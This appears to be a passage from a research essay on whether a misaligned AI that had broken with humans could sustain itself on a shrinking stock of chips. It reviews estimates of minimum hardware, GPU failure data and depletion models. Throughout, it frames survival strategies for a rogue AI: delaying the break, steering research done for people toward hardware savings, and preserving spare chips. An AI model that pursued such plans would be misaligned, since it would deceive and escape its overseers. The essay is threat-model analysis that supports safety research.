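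Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to help with research for AI progress to speed up without more human labour or training compute. Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of AI ability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Using engineers' reports, they roughly estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents became available, though it has been rising. They caution that the data and model are very uncertain, and that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute.

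This threshold is stricter than the efficiency reply requires, because the AI only has to improve faster than its chips fail, and its progress doesn't have to accelerate. But the threshold is also too lenient, because the calculation holds other inputs constant, while an AI on its own would lose the human researchers at once and the chips gradually. Human researchers also don't need chips to think, whereas every AI researcher occupies hardware that could otherwise run an experiment or operate a factory.

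### Three sources of improvement

How much a shortage of chips would slow progress depends on who makes the improvements, and when.

Until a misaligned AI breaks with humans, the whole industry works on efficiency with a growing supply of chips, so a shortage doesn't slow progress. The AI keeps every method found before the break, but can't add to these gains afterwards. If one more year of research cut the number of chips needed per copy to a third, it would make up for about five years of losing a fifth of the remaining chips each year. This gives a patient AI a reason to delay the break, and to steer any research it does for people towards methods that save hardware.

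**Improvements that humans publish afterwards.** If people survive and keep their own chip supply, they may go on publishing research and releasing models. An AI could then download the models and adopt methods that people had tested on far more hardware than it has. Some methods wouldn't help it, because they are useful only at a scale it can no longer reach or require new kinds of chips. People could also stop publishing, though this would somewhat slow their own progress. If the AI had killed everyone, there would be no new human research or models to use.

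The shortage has its full effect on improvements the AI must find alone, because the same chips run the AI researchers and their experiments. Eth and Davidson measure the returns to research with r, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. With constant hardware, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. They estimate r at roughly 0.5 to 2 after allowing for scarce compute for experiments. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from a period when compute was growing.

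Their model is easy to extend to chips that fail. Let E be efficiency, H the share of chips still working and R the total research done, with all three equal to 1 at the start. If research grows in proportion to the number of copies running, then

E = R^r and dR/dt = g × H × E

where g sets the initial pace. The table assumes that a fifth of the remaining chips fail each year and that efficiency at first grows at a rate of one doubling a year.

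| r | Highest efficiency ever reached | Years until fewer copies run than at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4× | 5 |
| 0.7 | 7× | 8 |
| 1.0 | 22× | 13 |
| 1.2 | 80× | 19 |

With constant hardware, efficiency would keep rising in every row, however slowly. With failing chips, it levels off even when r is somewhat above 1, because losing chips also means losing researchers. Under the formula, efficiency grows without limit only when r is above about 1.5, and such growth is impossible if the AI needs some minimum amount of hardware.

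The initial pace matters as much as r. Eth and Davidson suggest that efficiency might at first grow at a rate of one doubling a month once AI fully automates the research. From that starting rate, even with r at 0.7, efficiency would rise almost 30-fold in the first year and eventually more than 700-fold. Most of an isolated AI's progress would then come early, while nearly all of its chips still worked. An AI that had to use those chips to run power stations and factories would have fewer for research in the years when research would improve efficiency the most.

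## How little hardware could an expert-level AI run on?

Better methods can reduce the hardware an AI needs only down to some minimum, and nobody knows what that minimum is. Published guesses for one system as able as a leading human scientist range from a 1990s home computer to several thousand modern GPUs. Most of these guesses start from the human brain, because it achieves this ability on about 20 watts.

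### Counting the brain's operations

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. He gives most weight to counting the events in the brain that seem to do the computing. Neurons send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, across connections called synapses, so the estimate is

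FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

Multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is necessary. He relies less on the other methods, such as scaling up from computer models of the retina and the visual cortex.

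The RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card in early 2023, does about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At that speed, 10^15 FLOP/s takes about 12 cards and 10^17 takes about 1,200. Carlsmith warns against such conclusions because his figures assume plentiful, fast memory. He mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic strengths. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's figures aren't minimums either, since a computer might do the same tasks with less computation than the brain uses.

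### One gaming card

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, uses Carlsmith's method to reach a much bolder conclusion in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He sets the bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at doing science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He is 75% confident that a single RTX 4090 can run such a system at human speed, and 85% confident that one top gaming PC from 2033 can run it at a fifth of human speed or better. Both estimates allow about three years for improving efficiency after the method for building AGI becomes widely known.

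He first lowers two of Carlsmith's ranges. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15, because he traces the larger number to an unexplained figure in a talk, and he thinks 0.1 spikes per second is closer to the truth than 1. He accepts a range of 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second for the whole brain. He counts one FLOP for each, since one published model of how neurons combine their inputs amounts to simple logical operations. This gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly what the card can do.

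Byrnes considers this a very conservative upper bound, because an AI wouldn't have to imitate neurons. Similarly, a laptop needs vastly less computation to multiply two numbers directly than to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He guesses that using the brain's methods without simulating its cells would save another factor of 100, but he doesn't justify the number. He later added a real example of such savings. A programmer who wanted a perfect software copy of a 1990 games console struggled to run it on a 3-gigahertz PC, while imperfect copies had played the same games on 25-megahertz machines.

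Allowing one FLOP per spike is the weakest step in this part of the argument. The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, argues for 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second. With 10^14 synapses, that is 10^17 FLOP/s, or 1,200 cards. Byrnes's unexplained factor of 100 would reduce this to 12 cards. His conclusion can therefore hold despite a large error in the spike count only if that factor is right.

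### How much a scientist has to remember

Byrnes's estimate of memory is more speculative. He guesses that GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020, would fit in 100 GB with little loss. He also guesses that it contains 100 times as much information as any person about subjects such as vocabulary, celebrities and insects, so a person would have about 1 GB of this knowledge. He thinks this kind of knowledge occupies around a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB. As a check, he calculates that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 GB.

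One reader objected that this argument assumes what it has to prove, because it treats an early-2020s language model as already holding everything human language ability requires, and nobody knows how much that is. Another reader pointed to Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that the text of those books alone would take about 3 GB with good compression, and possibly much more. In June 2024 he raised his limit from 10 GB to 100 GB.

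He says the correction hardly changes his conclusion, but it matters for a single card. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so it can hold 10 GB of knowledge, but 100 GB would need five cards. The card can read about 1,000 GB a second, enough to go through 10 GB a hundred times a second but 100 GB only ten times.

An AI might avoid this by keeping most of its knowledge in slower storage. Byrnes notes that people often can't recall something until a remark reminds them of it, which suggests that most of a person's knowledge is inactive at any moment. DeepSeek's lookup tables already work similarly.

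Byrnes also admits that he had confused the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them wrong, until it has enough evidence to identify the few that are right. He thinks this matters for less than 1% of the brain's activity once it has learned its job. But he believes a real AGI would have to keep learning as it worked. An AI trying to make chips with salvaged tools would constantly face new problems, so it might need more of this capacity than a scientist in a familiar laboratory.

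### The case for a thousand GPUs

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on neuroscience and GPU programming, thinks memory rather than arithmetic limits how little hardware an AI could run on. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, he estimates that early AGI will need 100 to 1,000 high-end GPUs unless there is a huge breakthrough. A 2022 GPU could do up to 10^15 low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second from memory. A brain doesn't have this bottleneck because each synapse both stores information and computes with it.

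A reader who made the same case in a comment on Byrnes's post calculated that a model of the brain's 10^14 synapses would need the memory bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s if it has to move about 10^14 bytes a second. A second reader, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and one byte per connection, for a total of 68 terabytes. The engineer estimated that a system with enough memory would take about 960 data-centre GPUs.

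Byrnes replies that synapses are a poor measure of information. If one fact is used in a thousand calculations, a brain may need a thousand synapses for it, while a computer can store it once and look it up each time. The engineer conceded that an AI would probably not need exactly 68 terabytes, but still thought it would need far more than one gaming card.

The disagreement is then about whether storing knowledge more compactly requires more computation. Cannell's side argues that a brain uses so many synapses in order to do less work per thought, so an AI that squeezed the same knowledge into 10 GB would have to do far more arithmetic. Byrnes tested this by comparing GPT-3 with the language areas of the brain. He estimates that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP for something like one thought, while the language areas use 3 × 10^12 in the 0.3 seconds a thought might take, which would mean that the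 more compact system also does less arithmetic. His critic recalculated and found the two about equal, and added that the brain had learned language from perhaps a hundredth of the data. GPT-3 also reasoned much worse than a person, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much computation it takes to think like a scientist.

Cannell's figure is the size of the smallest useful cluster, and the average per copy is much lower. He expects 1,000 GPUs to run 100 to 1,000 agents at human speed or faster, or one to ten GPUs per agent, provided the agents share most of their memory. The sharing works for a large population of similar copies, but an AI with 50 GPUs left couldn't run even one copy at full speed.

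Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a higher number. When Byrnes wrote his post, the median estimate from 108 of them was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s (about 3,600 RTX 4090s) for a human-level system five years after the first demonstration. Few had explained their reasoning. Byrnes suspects that some expected no important new methods, or had in mind a system that would pass the site's easier test by brute force.

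| Estimate | Requirement | Number of GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, original | 10^14 FLOP/s and 10 GB | 1 |
| Byrnes, corrected | 10^14 FLOP/s and up to 100 GB | 1 to 5 |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 FLOP/s, ignoring memory | 12 |
| Cannell | Memory and bandwidth for a brain-sized model | 100 to 1,000 |
| Dalrymple | 10^17 FLOP/s, ignoring memory | 1,200 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 3,600 |

Except in Cannell's row, the GPUs are RTX 4090s.

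Byrnes says his scenario of robots built from salvage would fail if each robot needed 10,000 high-end GPUs, and all of these estimates are below that. But the amount of hardware would have to grow with the number of robots, and at the Metaculus figure, eight robots would already need 29,000 cards. The AI could reduce this number by giving the robots simple autopilots and stepping in only when one got stuck.

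### Guesses far below the brain

Yudkowsky has suggested that much smaller machines could be enough. He thinks a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with worse fine motor control. He thinks human researchers might manage it on a home computer from 1995, after something like a hundred or a thousand years of work.

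Byrnes could find no written argument for either guess. He cites an objection that a 286 is too slow to process video. This takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which is more than the chip can do. A 286 can also address only 16 megabytes of memory, less than a six-hundredth of Byrnes's original 10 GB, and it is too slow to make up for missing knowledge by working it out again.

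A reader defended the 1995 computer by arguing that it could hold the genome of a simple bacterium and a model of the bacterium's largest protein, and so might be able to design better hardware for itself. But a program that designs proteins is much narrower than a scientist, and somebody would still have to build what it designed. If finding the necessary methods took even a few decades, an isolated AI's chips would probably fail first.

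Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has a better reason for thinking that the brain may be a loose upper bound. A program smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess, a game people once assumed made heavy demands on human intelligence. Byrnes estimates that a network with under 50 million parameters is enough, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thinks a mind no bigger than a crow's could conceivably outdo people at science if its design suited the task. However, a chess player needs to know nothing about the world beyond a few fixed rules, whereas an engineer repairing a pump needs to know about metals, seals, lubricants and electricity.

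In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell rejects Yudkowsky's claim that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires, and argues that the brain is close to the practical limit of energy efficiency. Readers replied that this hardly matters, because an AI could fill a factory with hardware and power it. An AI with a shrinking stock of chips couldn't do that. But Cannell's argument is mainly about energy, and a system that wastes energy could still run on few chips.

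### Why twelve orders of magnitude is not a floor

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, gives a much larger figure for possible savings. It estimates that better software could multiply the useful output of a given amount of compute by about a trillion (10^12). This does not mean that an AI could run on a trillionth of its present hardware, since a trillion-parameter model shrunk by that factor would have only one parameter.

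The estimate is about training. A human uses about 10^24 FLOP to learn over a lifetime, and the note assumes that GPT-6 will need 10^29, which leaves room for at least five orders of magnitude of improvement in efficiency. The note adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because human learning is far from ideal. People spend little of their lives on focused study, their teaching material could be much better, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible brain. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

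Most of these improvements would let a system learn the same things with less computation, without making the finished system smaller. A student with a better textbook learns faster but doesn't end up with a smaller brain. The lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP is about what a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s uses in 30 years. Teaching it the same things in three years would cut the training compute by 90%, but it would still need 10^15 FLOP/s to think.

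The starting point is also a projection. The largest training runs discussed earlier used around 10^26 FLOP. Starting from that figure reduces the first part of the estimate from five orders of magnitude to two, and the total to between 6 and 12. Training that takes less compute would help an isolated AI build a successor, but the AI would still need enough memory to run it.

### What the models of 2026 need

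Existing language models provide evidence that doesn't depend on neuroscience. Their makers have not shown that they match John von Neumann's ability, but open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months on most measures, and anyone can work out what hardware the open models need.

| Model | Memory at 4 bits | Data-centre chips of 80 GB | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with 27 billion parameters | about 15 GB | 1 | 1 |
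| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 276 GB | 4 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4, larger version | 800 GB | 10 | 34 |

The figures for the two DeepSeek models cover only the parameters, so processing a long text would take extra memory. V4.1-Flash also keeps its lookup tables in ordinary memory.

Companies use far more chips than this. A discussion in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* quotes DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, which gives 320 GPUs as the smallest unit for producing text. At 80 GB each, those GPUs have 25.6 terabytes of total memory, but V3's 671 billion parameters take only 671 GB at 8 bits and would fit on nine of them. DeepSeek chose a large unit to serve many users cheaply, which an AI running just one copy of itself could forgo.

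These models support Cannell's claim that memory is the main constraint, but not his estimate of how much is needed. The larger V4 model does about 10^11 FLOP for each token. In *Contra Yudkowsky*, Cannell puts the speed of human thought at roughly ten tokens a second. At that speed V4 needs 10^12 FLOP/s, about a hundredth of what Byrnes allows for a brain. One RTX 4090 is therefore fast enough to run a single copy, but V4 would need as much memory as 34 of those cards have.

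Ten tokens a second may be too slow for a fair comparison, because a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens about a problem that an expert solves at a glance. Even so, the low figure is surprising. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Cotra once thought it quite unlikely that a human-level model could run on 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per second of thought, because that would make it much more efficient than a brain. Models in that range are now close to the frontier, though they can't yet replace a senior scientist.

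If speed doesn't matter, one card is already enough to run either DeepSeek model. With its rarely used experts stored on a fast drive, the larger V4 model would generate 35,000 tokens a day, or about an hour of thought at Cannell's human pace. V4.1-Flash activates only 16 billion parameters per token, or 8 GB at 4 bits, so it could generate about three hours' worth a day. An AI running at these speeds could plan a repair, but it couldn't guide a robot's hands in real time.

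A model that fits entirely on one gaming card is faster, but it trails frontier models by 6 to 12 months on many benchmarks and has less room for detailed knowledge. A few dozen gigabytes therefore looks like an optimistic estimate of the memory a language model would need to match a leading scientist.

Language models may need to be much larger to reach that level. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) guessed that 10 to 100 trillion parameters might bring AI close to AGI. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size would fill 63 to 625 chips with 80 GB of memory each, close to Cannell's range. The guess is four years old, and better training has since made smaller models much more capable. But the last steps to expert-level science could still require a model that large.

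### If language models are all there is

Byrnes's single-card estimate is for a different kind of AI from today's language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never carry out long, ambitious projects without help, however much their developers improve them. He expects someone to discover a simpler and far more efficient way of learning, closer to the one in the human cortex, and guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away. He takes the cortex as proof that such an algorithm exists, and thinks it must be fairly simple because the genome that describes it is small. He accepts that he could be wrong about language models.

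AI already does research at Anthropic with only high-level supervision, which is some evidence against his view. If language models go on to do expert science unaided, the efficiency reply doesn't depend on his new method. One copy would run on anywhere from a handful to several hundred data-centre chips, depending on how large the model had to be. The AI could not run at full speed on one gaming card, which would rule out the easiest version of the story about robots built from scrap. Training a successor would also be expensive.

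Byrnes could instead be right that language models fall short but wrong about how efficient the alternative will be. His list of ways his estimate might fail begins with researchers missing some principle that saves the brain an enormous amount of computation, and making up for it with more hardware. The minimum hardware requirement could then be thousands of times higher than he expects, near or above the Metaculus figure.

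If Byrnes is right on both counts, the AI that runs on one card would be a different kind from the one people worry about today. A misaligned language model couldn't compress itself into the new system, which would learn in a different way and start from random parameters. It would have to discover the method, which he doubts language models will do on their own, and then entrust its plans to a system that shares none of its parameters. This is a harder version of the problem Salib describes, because the language model couldn't assume that anything it knew about its own goals applied to the new system.

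Training the successor, at least, might take little hardware. A person takes about 20 years to become a competent engineer, so by Byrnes's comparison, training takes about 20 times the computation of a year's work. A single card running at the brain's pace would take 20 years and would probably fail before finishing. Twenty cards could finish in one year if the work divides evenly among them.

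## How long could a fixed stock of chips last?

An AI that needs only a few chips still needs them to keep working. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs last about five to seven years. Byrnes has argued that they can last for decades, especially if an AI that can't replace them keeps them clean and runs them well below their maximum rated temperature. Part of the disagreement is over the word "lifetime", which can mean the period over which a company writes off a chip in its accounts, the time until the chip is no longer economical to run, or the time until it physically fails.

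### Retirement, interruption and failure

Companies spread the cost of a chip over an accounting life that they choose in advance. A company that pays $30,000 for a chip and chooses six years records a cost of $5,000 a year. The chip may break after one year or still be running after ten.

A chip becomes economically obsolete when its owner can do better with another one. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so after six years the same money buys almost five times as much computing. A company with limited electricity or floor space may then scrap chips that still work. When computing is scarce, old chips keep their value for longer. By May 2026, GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with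 the computing power of about 300,000 H100s.

An AI cut off from new chips would have no better ones to switch to, so it would run its old ones until they physically failed. Many faults don't permanently disable a chip, and restarting a program or resetting the chip often fixes them.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* says Nvidia's data-centre chips likely have a typical lifespan of three to six years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the exact figures are controversial. Such ranges probably reflect when owners retire chips as much as when chips break.

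### How often chips fail

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training run for Llama 3 in 2024. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100 GPUs. That is about one every three hours across the whole cluster, or one per GPU every 5.8 years. GPUs and the links between them caused 30% of the interruptions, and the GPUs' memory caused 17%. Together, they caused about 8 interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs. Most of the rest came from software and the network.

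A training run stops whenever any one of its thousands of chips has a problem, but a small model needs few chips, so it would be interrupted much less often. At Meta's rate, a copy of an AI running on ten chips would be interrupted about every seven months, and a copy on a single chip every 5.8 years.

Many interruptions leave the chips usable. *Leto* (2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same chips from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. Restarting on the same chips resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. If those shares applied to the hardware failures in Meta's run, between 2 and 6 of every 100 GPUs would need more than a restart each year, and a reset would be enough for some of them.

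Training interruptions are a poor measure of chip durability. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that memory errors occur 3.2 times as often on an H100 as on the older A100. Yet when Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 A100s, it had to restart every 14 hours, more than three times as often per GPU as in the Llama 3 run. The older chips had more reliable memory, so the difference probably came from the software and the rest of the cluster.

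*ReviveMoE* (2026) gives a higher figure for IBM's AI clusters, where 2 to 5% of hardware failed each month and many of the failures required repair by the vendor. If that percentage refers to servers with eight GPUs each, and a GPU was at fault every time, there were between 3 and 7.5 failures a year per 100 GPUs. Servers also contain drives, power supplies and network cards that can fail, so the rate for GPUs would be lower.

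*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) followed 848 GPUs, about half of them A100s, for 855 days in the Delta system at the University of Illinois. It recorded 63,253 errors, but about 39,000 were memory errors on four GPUs, and one GPU produced 99% of those. After a serious error, operators could usually reset the GPU or reboot its server, and the server was out of service for only 0.3 hours on average.

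A GPU can automatically correct an error in one bit of memory, but not in two bits at once. Only six of Delta's GPUs had double-bit errors, mostly during testing, and the operators probably replaced them. That is about 0.3 per 100 GPUs a year. Another 31 times, a GPU lost contact with its server. If each incident had permanently disabled a different GPU, the rate would rise to about 2 per 100 a year. However, the A100s were busy only about half the time, and the other GPUs even less. In early results, Delta's 320 H100s had ten double-bit errors and ran out of spare memory rows five times, even though they were busy only about 20% of the time. This may point to a problem with their memory.

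The longest large record of GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. *SSH-Net* (2026) uses a cleaned version of the data with 19,319 GPUs, including replacements. Of these, 3,093 first failed with a double-bit memory error and 1,127 first failed by losing contact with the server. The other 78% had neither kind of failure while they were in use. That is roughly 4 first failures a year per 100 GPUs. A GPU could fail more than once, so a first failure didn't always end its life.

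| System | Event | Events per 100 GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run | Any unexpected interruption | 17 |
| Llama 3 run | Interruption caused by a GPU, its links or its memory | 8 |
| Titan | A GPU's first serious failure | about 4 |
| Delta, without H100s | A GPU with a double-bit memory error | 0.3 |

These rates suggest that a typical chip physically lasts longer than five to seven years. At Titan's rate, about a fifth of GPUs would have a serious failure within six years. At Meta's rate of hardware interruptions, more than 60% of GPUs would still work after six years, even if every interruption destroyed one.

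There is much less evidence that chips could last for decades. Titan shut down after almost seven years, and Nvidia first shipped the H100 in late 2022, so the oldest H100s are about four years old. Titan's GPUs also drew far less power than an H100. Byrnes may be right, but nobody has tracked a large number of AI chips for long enough to know.

A chip can also keep running while producing wrong results. *Unix Tools* says that large training runs should expect such silent errors every week or two. An AI with old chips would have to keep testing them, and it might have to stop using some that still appeared to work.

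### Why heat and voltage matter

Electricity and heat gradually damage a chip even though it has no moving parts. Current in its thin metal wires pushes atoms along until a gap opens in one wire or two wires touch. Engineers call this electromigration and usually describe it with Black's equation:

mean life = A × J^(−n) × e^(E/kT)

J is the current per unit area of wire, T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant. E is the energy barrier the atoms have to overcome, and A and n depend on the material. If n is 2, halving the current makes the wire last four times as long.

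Temperature has a large effect because it is in the exponent. With E at 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption in reliability testing, cooling a wire from 80 °C to 60 °C makes it last about four times as long.

High voltage damages the thin insulating layer in each transistor. Defects build up until current leaks through and the transistor fails. Voltage and heat together also trap charge in transistors, which slows them down until the chip makes mistakes at its normal speed. A lower clock speed can postpone those mistakes and lets the chip run at a lower voltage, which reduces current and heat. An AI could therefore make its chips last longer by running them more slowly.

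Turning a chip off and on causes other damage. Silicon, solder and circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, so repeated heating and cooling can crack the joints between them. Cui and colleagues list contacts that fail this way as one reason GPUs lose their connection to the server. A chip that ran only on solar power and stopped every night would heat and cool about 3,650 times in ten years.

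Titan's records show the effect of heat on GPUs in practice. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) describes a temperature gradient from the bottom to the top of Titan's cabinets, and *SSH-Net* found that GPUs in the top section survived less well than those at the bottom. Ostrouchov and colleagues also concluded that a GPU's reliability depended on how well it got rid of heat.

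Newer GPUs have better protection against double-bit memory errors, the most common serious fault on Titan. On earlier GPUs, such an error immediately stopped the GPU until someone reset it. Cui and colleagues note that the A100's generation can replace up to 512 faulty rows of memory with spare rows, and that its protections kept the GPU running after about 71% of double-bit errors. A chip can eventually run out of spare rows in one part of its memory, and it then can't replace faulty rows there.

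### How many chips there are

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Because new chips take months to install, only about 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, and the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the total.

Epoch AI weights each chip in these counts by how many 8-bit operations it can do per second, so one physical TPUv7 chip from Google counts as about 2.3 H100s. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next by October 2025, excluding China. The total leaves out gaming cards, which Byrnes expects an AI to salvage from houses, and includes chips that owners have since retired.

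Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip designer Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s. If total 2026 sales follow the trend, the total stock will pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

Rapid growth also keeps the stock young. The stock tripled in 2025, so two thirds of the computing power sold by the end of that year was less than a year old. An AI that lost its suppliers now would start with mostly new chips, but nobody has yet observed how long those types last.

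### Three ways a stock could run down

How long a stock lasts depends on whether chips fail at random, wear out together, or can be stored until needed. The inputs in these three cases are illustrative. Suppose an AI has S = 100,000 identical chips and gets no more. It needs at least m chips, its hardware floor.

**Random failures.** If old chips are no more likely to fail than new ones, and r is the yearly failure rate, the expected number left after t years is

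N(t) = S × e^(−rt)

Setting N(t) equal to m gives the time until the stock reaches the floor:

t = ln(S/m) / r

With r = 0.09, slightly above the hardware failure rate in Meta's run, the stock takes 77 years to fall to a floor of 100 chips and 128 years to fall to a floor of one. Each tenfold reduction in the floor adds 26 years, so efficiency gains can make the stock last much longer.

**Wearing out together.** Engineers often describe wear with a Weibull distribution:

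N(t) = S × e^(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ is the age by which 63% of chips have failed. The shape k determines how quickly the risk rises with age, and k = 1 brings back random failures. With λ = 10 years and k = 3, about 12% of the chips fail in the first five years, 63% in the first ten and 99.97% in the first 20. The time to reach the floor is now

t = λ × (ln(S/m))^(1/k)

This gives 19 years if the AI needs at least 100 chips and 23 years if it needs only one. A hundredfold gain in efficiency adds less than four years because by then the remaining chips are failing very quickly.

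A larger stock doesn't help much either, since only the ratio S/m matters. With 20 million chips instead of 100,000, the AI would reach a floor of 100 after 23 years instead of 19. Better care would help much more. Doubling λ to 20 years would double these times, so a stock of 100,000 chips would take 38 years to reach a floor of 100.

**Spares in storage.** An AI could also run only m chips and keep the others switched off until it needed them. If stored chips didn't age at all, a stock of S chips would last about S/m times as long as one chip. With 1,000 chips for every one in use and an average chip life of 11 years, the stock would last about 11,000 years.

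Chips do age in storage, however. Moisture corrodes contacts, and the memory that holds a chip's basic software slowly loses its charge. If running chips fail at rate r and stored ones at a lower rate s, the spares run out after

t = (1/s) × ln(1 + (s/r) × (S/m − 1))

If s equals r, this becomes the formula for random failures. If s is close to zero, the time grows in proportion to S/m. The table uses 9% a year for running chips and 1% for stored ones, though no study of AI chips supports the 1% figure.

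| Floor | Random failures | Wearing out together | Spares in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 26 years | 13 years | 69 years |
| 100 chips | 77 years | 19 years | about 470 years |
| 1 chip | 128 years | 23 years | about 930 years |

Even a storage failure rate of 1% a year would cut the time the stock would last from 11,000 years to about 470. If the stored chips also aged together, with Weibull-distributed lifetimes (λ = 30 years, k = 3), the stock would fall to 100 chips within 57 years, no matter how few the AI used.

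### Which pattern fits the evidence

We can't tell from the total number of failures on Titan whether its GPUs failed at random or wore out. About 22% of them had a serious failure during roughly six productive years. Random failures at 4% a year would give 21% after six years, and the wear-out curve above gives 19%. The two curves nearly agree over the period anyone has observed, but they diverge widely after that. If the AI needs at least 100 chips, the stock would last 173 years with random failures and 19 years with wear.

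Other evidence suggests that a stock would pass through both patterns. Most of Delta's double-bit errors occurred during testing, which is typical of chips with manufacturing defects. Once operators have removed the defective chips, failures in the first few years can look fairly random. Meta's run lasted 54 days, which is too short to show ageing.

It is implausible that chips would keep failing at a constant random rate in later decades. At Delta's failure rate of 0.3% a year, the formula gives about 2,300 years for 100,000 chips to fall to 100. Electromigration and damage to insulation accumulate with use, so the failure rate must eventually rise.

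Chips can also share a weakness. Titan's operators had to make three rounds of repairs, two to the GPUs' mechanical assembly and one to their circuit boards. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) analyses only Titan's old batch of GPUs, to avoid large biases in its estimates. An AI that had mostly one or two recent chip models would face the same danger, and it couldn't ask the manufacturer for a better batch.

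If chips fail both randomly and from wear, how long the stock lasts depends mostly on which kind of failure is faster late in a chip's life. With random failures at 9% a year added to the wear-out curve, the stock lasts about 17 years for a floor of 100 chips and 21 years for a floor of one. It is therefore safer to assume wear beyond the first decade, although the ten-year value for λ is only a guess.

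Differences between chips would make the decline more gradual. Suppose 1% of the 100,000 chips run cool enough to have a λ of 40 years instead of ten, which is about the improvement Black's equation gives for running 20 °C cooler. Those 1,000 chips alone would keep the stock above 100 for 53 years. An AI could do this by setting aside a small part of its stock and running it gently. Byrnes's figure of decades is therefore plausible for a small, well-kept group of chips, but not for a large stock running at full power.

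### More copies at first, then fewer

Suppose that each copy of an AI needs 100 chips at first, that this number falls threefold a year, and that 9% of the chips fail each year. The number of copies the stock can support then grows by a factor of

3 × 0.91 ≈ 2.7

a year. If a copy can't run on less than one chip, the growth ends after about 4.2 years. From then on, every failed chip means one copy fewer.

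The table tracks a stock of 100,000 chips, which initially supports 1,000 copies. The last column uses the wear-out curve instead of random failures.

| Years | Copies, random failures | Copies, chips wearing out together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 63,800 | 88,200 |
| 10 | 40,700 | 36,800 |
| 15 | 25,900 | 3,400 |
| 20 | 16,500 | 34 |

With random failures, the AI would still have more copies after 50 years than it started with. If the chips wore out together, it would have fewer than its original 1,000 copies in less than 17 years. The threefold rate is for training compute and is optimistic here. At a slower rate, the number of copies would peak later and at a lower level, because more chips would fail before each copy could fit on a single chip.

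### Compared with the time to build a new supply

The stock has to last until the AI can make chips for itself. *The Silicon Leash* estimates that AI will depend on human chipmaking for 10 to 20 years, and Lee thinks restarting the factories without their staff could take decades. Neither estimate is for an AI working alone with a shrinking number of chips.

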